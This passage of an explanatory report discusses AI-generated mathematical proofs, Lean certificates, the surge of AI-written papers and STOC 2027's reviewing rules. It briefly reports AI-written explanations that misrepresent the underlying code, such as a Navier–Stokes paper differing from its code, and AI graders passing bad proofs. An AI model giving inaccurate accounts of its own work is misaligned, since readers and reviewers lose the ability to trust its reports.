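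Other results still depend on unproved assumptions. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. Christopher Hooley proved in 1967 that infinitely many primes p have the longest possible cycle, p − 1 digits, but his proof assumes the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Alpöge's theorem covers. Extending the theorem to that family would probably require knowing which steps of its proof rely on special properties of Dirichlet L-functions, and the certificate doesn't help identify them.

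The Riemann hypothesis is also unusual in how many results already depend on it. Mathematicians have been working out its consequences since 1859. Learning the answer to a more obscure problem may change very little, so DeMillo and Lipton's view of unreadable proofs is more convincing for such problems.

### Theorems as evidence of new ideas

David Bessis, a former research mathematician, thinks the main value of a hard theorem was always indirect. He writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that solving a big conjecture used to be a "cryptographic proof" that someone had found a new concept. Mathematicians got credit for the theorem, even though the concept did more for mathematics. In Bessis's own work on an abstract theory of symmetry, one of his favourite theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. One of those definitions was later key to his solution of a well-known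 conjecture, and that solution made his reputation.

An AI system can prove a theorem without supplying a concept that people can use. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports Bessis's concern that proofs checked in Lean may provide few of the insights researchers usually get from a new proof.

Alpöge's proof does seem to contain a new idea, the chain of theta lifts, but a certificate would look the same with or without one. Readers learned which idea to look for from four pages of prose, and could then search the code for it. This supports Bessis's view that the certificate alone adds little understanding, but it also suggests that a short explanation from the author can help a lot.

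Bessis also describes how a finished result can discourage further work. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive to do so. Discussing the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Tao similarly warned that an AI solution could contaminate a problem "as a source of further advances". So far the opposite has happened with the Riemann hypothesis, since people began writing guides within a day. But it is the most famous problem in mathematics, and a lesser theorem might not attract volunteers.

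### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), published in Proofs and Prompts a week before Alpöge's release, he argues that doubting a claim is also a way of learning about it. In an example he borrows from Bessis, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why this is impossible. A Lean certificate removes the doubt without helping the doubter see why the theorem is true.

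De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply a similar standard to Alpöge's proof. They think a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. They also think it should let readers believe the theorem without relying on anyone else's word, because a reader can in principle check every step alone.

Running con-leche at home does not quite meet this standard, because the user still depends on the people who wrote the checker and those who reviewed Mathlib. Friedman's description is therefore fair, but Lean is an unusually open authority. Anyone can rerun the check, inspect the kernel or write another one. Mathematicians also rely on one another's word outside their specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. Few people, for instance, have read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The difference is that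 for each part of that proof, there was once a person who understood it. The objection is a good reason not to treat a certificate as an explanation, but it casts little doubt on the theorem.

### Turning the code back into an explanation

Some mathematicians think that certainty can come first and understanding later. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand their subject, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. François Charton of Axiom Math told Physics World that AI systems can translate proofs into Lean and can also turn a Lean proof back into a sketch or a set of lemmas that a mathematician can use.

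One way to start making the proof readable is to shorten it. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an unreadable proof may have an equivalent version that people can follow, and that looking for shorter versions is a reasonable way to find it. Suppose a proof repeats the same 100-line argument in 50 places. Stating the argument once as a lemma and citing it 50 times reduces 5,000 lines to about 150. It also gives the reader a named idea to think about. Alpöge's code can probably be shortened a lot, since he says it contains so much junk, and Rubinstein's page already links to checks of a shortened proof from 25 November.

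However, short proofs are not always enlightening, and Letovsky accepts that a proof may be easy to follow without giving insight. For example, the calculation 1681 = 41 × 41 shows that the claim about n² + n + 41 is false, but not why. Someone still has to look for a version of the proof that explains the result.

An AI-written explanation of Lean code can also misrepresent it, just as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code differed from its paper. Rubinstein's guide reduces this risk by recording which facts it takes from the Lean code, so that readers can compare the two. Lean can also check whether a mathematician's simpler restatement of part of the argument still leads to the Riemann hypothesis.

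The main practical advantage of having the certificate first is that anyone who now works on Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses knows that a complete proof exists. People who try to explain a new proof normally risk spending months on an argument that turns out to be wrong. However, a hypothesis that the guide has mistranslated could still be false.

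## The STOC 2027 rules: asking authors to show that they understand

Dozens of volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but an ordinary paper gets only a few referees, and an editor has to find them. In 2026 AI greatly reduced the work of writing a paper but reduced the work of refereeing one much less. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded by requiring authors to explain their work to reviewers on video.

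### More papers for the same referees

Mathematicians usually post new papers on arXiv, a public server that does not referee submissions, before sending them to a journal. According to *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026), the number of mathematics papers posted there rose 56% between January and August 2026, from 4,040 to 6,307 a month. Some of that increase could be seasonal, but *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) reports that monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. Harlev hopes that people are simply solving problems faster, but expects that at least some of the extra papers are "slop".

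David Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, thinks he could now produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions, and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. A referee who receives such a paper can't tell whether its author did that reading. Mathematicians also referee partly because they want others to referee their own papers, and an AI system that writes papers doesn't referee any in return. Craven expects editors to avoid heavy AI users when they look for referees, which would send more requests to everyone else. Refereeing is already slow, and in First Proof's June round it took up to a day and a half of expert time for each solution.

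Conferences have an extra difficulty because all their papers arrive at one deadline. According to STOC, submissions rose by 50% at SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, and by 66% at ITCS 2027, another theory conference. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had 42 SODA papers to review. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), he classifies at least 12 of them as low-quality and "AI-heavy". Half of these were obvious and half were much harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished first few pages and had not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. In another case, the authors admitted that a language model had written the whole submission and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would get past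 human referees, and planned to train their paper-writing model on the referees' comments.

Twelve papers out of 42 is 29%. If submissions grow by 50%, the added papers make up a third of the new total, so weak AI-written papers could account for most of SODA's growth, as Kretschmer suspects. But the 42 papers come from one reviewer's pile, and SODA hid the authors' names, so Kretschmer could not tell who had sent them.

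### What each STOC rule is for

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's 99-member program committee describes its new rules as experiments. The committee worries about the number of papers, weak papers from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. The last worry is new, because a model can now solve an important open problem for someone who doesn't understand the problem or why it matters.

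| Rule | Purpose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Leave time to discuss each paper | Weak papers from many different authors |
| Named authors | Make authors stand behind their work, and help the committee avoid conflicts of interest | Authors with no reputation to lose |
| Public submissions | Discourage unfinished drafts, and let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality | A finished paper that is wrong |
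| A video by an author | Check that the authors understand the result and can present it | A false proof that the author explains well |
| AI allowed for everyone, with disclosure | Help authors and reviewers, and tell readers what AI did | A misleading disclosure |

The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and an author has to appear in it. STOC's instructions allow AI to help with slides and editing but not to give the talk. Authors have to explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the hardest steps, and they can't use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. The committee treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

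The committee says the paper is still the main thing it evaluates. But its instructions let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the mathematics, and they do not define a poor talk. Reviewers also do not have to watch the videos, so the committee might reject one paper because of its talk and accept another whose talk nobody watched.

Huiberts (2026) recalls in *The STOC Video* that STOC began asking for videos in 2020 because of COVID. Huiberts spends half a week on each one. The new rule requires only an unpolished recording, which should take much less time.

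STOC's call for papers also gives substantial weight to exposition, and the committee may reject a paper without full review if reviewers would have to search for or reconstruct its main ideas. Many of OpenAI's October papers would be at risk under this rule, whether or not their theorems are true. However, the committee has to read only the first twelve pages after the title page and may skip the rest. SODA had a similar policy that covered ten pages, which is how the paper with the empty proofs earned its good scores.

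Naming the authors also has a drawback. First Proof's reason for hiding the names of AI systems applies to people too, since an unknown student may get a less generous reading than a famous professor. But the SODA authors who never read their own paper might have hesitated to put their names on it in public.

### Twice as many papers

STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers just after the deadline of 2 November. The committee wrote that the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions", which almost certainly means 800 each rather than 800 in total. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers for 2027. That is 50% to 100% more than 800, which fits the growth at SODA and ITCS, but it would be three to four times as many as 400 a year.

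Submissions roughly doubled and slightly exceeded the top of the forecast, despite the limit of five per author. The limit restrains only authors who would otherwise submit more than five papers. A thousand people who each submit two papers produce 2,000 papers without breaking it. ICLR had also introduced a quota, according to Harlev, and its submissions tripled. Neither case proves that limits are useless, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

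If each paper needs three reports, each of the 99 committee members has to supply or arrange about 50, compared with about 24 in earlier years. Watching the videos for 50 papers would take 17 to 25 hours. The committee lets reviewers use AI to check proofs and earlier work, as long as they make the judgements themselves and disclose that they used it. This may save some time, but AI graders still pass bad proofs.

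### Disclosure and responsibility

Most other guidelines ask authors to say what they did rather than show what they know. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 conference in Leiden. It appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Alper and colleagues recommend that every paper include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. They write that responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work "remains exclusively with the human authors". They also say that authors should actively try to find the sources of AI-supplied ideas, and say so in the paper when they can't.

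This would have helped with the uncited papers behind several AI proofs, but it does not require authors to understand their proofs. Someone can accept responsibility for a proof without being able to explain it. The declaration comes closest to STOC's rule when it suggests that professional organisations could require "human descriptions of central arguments obtained by automated tools".

A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October went further. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) says that authors should together understand their paper "at a granular level" unless each has a clearly defined role, and that checking the proof with Lean or AI does not replace this duty. Levent Alpöge would not meet that standard as the sole author of his Riemann hypothesis proof. To address unreadable proofs, the report recommends giving more credit to people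 who turn them into readable mathematics, and less to whoever proves a result first when AI can prove it easily.

Disclosure works only if authors are honest and the rules are clear. Kretschmer wants detailed disclosures to be mandatory, but found that SODA's existing requirement was too vague to be very useful. Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and few who followed it gave enough detail. Banning AI text is not an obvious alternative. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited it in 2026 but will allow it with disclosure in 2027 (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

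Fortnow (2026) also warns in *How Will We Judge?* that once departments use disclosures to judge candidates, people will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters are little help if AI writes those too.

### Three papers and a blackboard

Fortnow instead quotes hiring advice from a group of theory faculty. They suggest that a committee consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The committee would then test how well the candidate understands them, for example through a "chalk talk" at a blackboard.

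This addresses the cause of the flood more directly than STOC's limit does. Harlev describes why authors now hurry. After using AI to solve a significant problem in queueing theory, Harlev and an adviser spent three weeks refining the proof until it showed the right idea clearly. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that somebody else would publish first. When the job market rewards the number of solved problems, those three weeks look like a mistake. If only three papers count, a fourth adds nothing, and time spent improving the first three is worthwhile.

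Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that this is already common in Europe. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. German and Dutch research funders also consider only a few publications. This suggests that the rule is workable, but the experience predates the surge in AI-written papers, so it doesn't show how well the rule works when there are many of them.

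### Explaining a proof and having a correct one

A good explanation is limited evidence that a proof is correct. Andrew Wiles understood his subject as well as anyone, but his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap. A speaker could also sincerely believe the false argument about random fields from First Proof's first test and give a clear talk on it.

Conversely, Alpöge's theorem is certain although he can't explain the whole proof. He could probably give an interesting half-hour talk about its main idea, so a video might not show how much of the rest he had yet to master.

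A good talk also doesn't show who found the proof. Dana Moshkovitz can explain the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but she had no part in finding it. This doesn't matter much to a conference that wants good talks, and the Harvard summit would give her credit for the explanation. It matters more to a department that wants to know whether a candidate can find new ideas.

A recorded talk is also easier to fake than a live one, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote and repeat the recording until it sounds natural. At a blackboard, listeners can interrupt with questions. If a speaker presented a false proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a listener could ask how the proof gets from n = 39 to n = 40. A speaker who understood the claim would try the step and find the mistake, but one who had only memorised the script would repeat that the argument is standard. A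 department can ask such questions of a handful of finalists, but STOC could hardly do so for 1,665 papers.

Some authors who understand their work will give poor talks because they are nervous or speaking a foreign language. STOC ignores production quality and lets authors request exceptions, but a reviewer may still mistake hesitant English for poor understanding. The video best shows whether an author can give a useful talk at the conference, which is the committee's narrower question.

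### Objections and unfinished reviewing

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes almost the opposite of STOC's emphasis on exposition, arguing that reviewers should ignore the quality of the writing because AI can write fluent text for anyone. Authors would submit a 1,500-word summary with an appendix that machines can verify. People would judge whether the question was worth pursuing, and AI models would check the rest.

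In mathematics, a Lean proof could serve as the appendix. A conference can still reward clear exposition because it helps readers, even though Kostakos is right that good prose is no longer evidence of good work.

In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, Omer Reingold (2026), a computer scientist at Stanford, compares his colleagues' reactions to the stages of grief. "Bargaining" is the hope that research can carry on much as before if, for example, conferences adjust their rules a little. Reingold accepts that the publication system has urgent problems, but worries that people will mistake repairs for an answer to the larger change. STOC's committee does not claim that its rules are such an answer.

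The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. As of early December, it had not published how many papers it lost at the video deadline, how many videos reviewers had watched or how many papers had failed because of a talk. Even with those figures, it will be hard to tell why the conference got better or worse, because the committee introduced all its rules at once while the models were also improving. Comparing reviewers' scores from before and after they watched a video would measure more directly what the videos add.

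FOCS, the other leading general conference in the field, has not decided what to do. Its organisers are running a survey on possible changes to reviewing, which is open until 4 January (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). STOC meets in Atlanta from 6 to 10 June, and audiences there can question authors in person.
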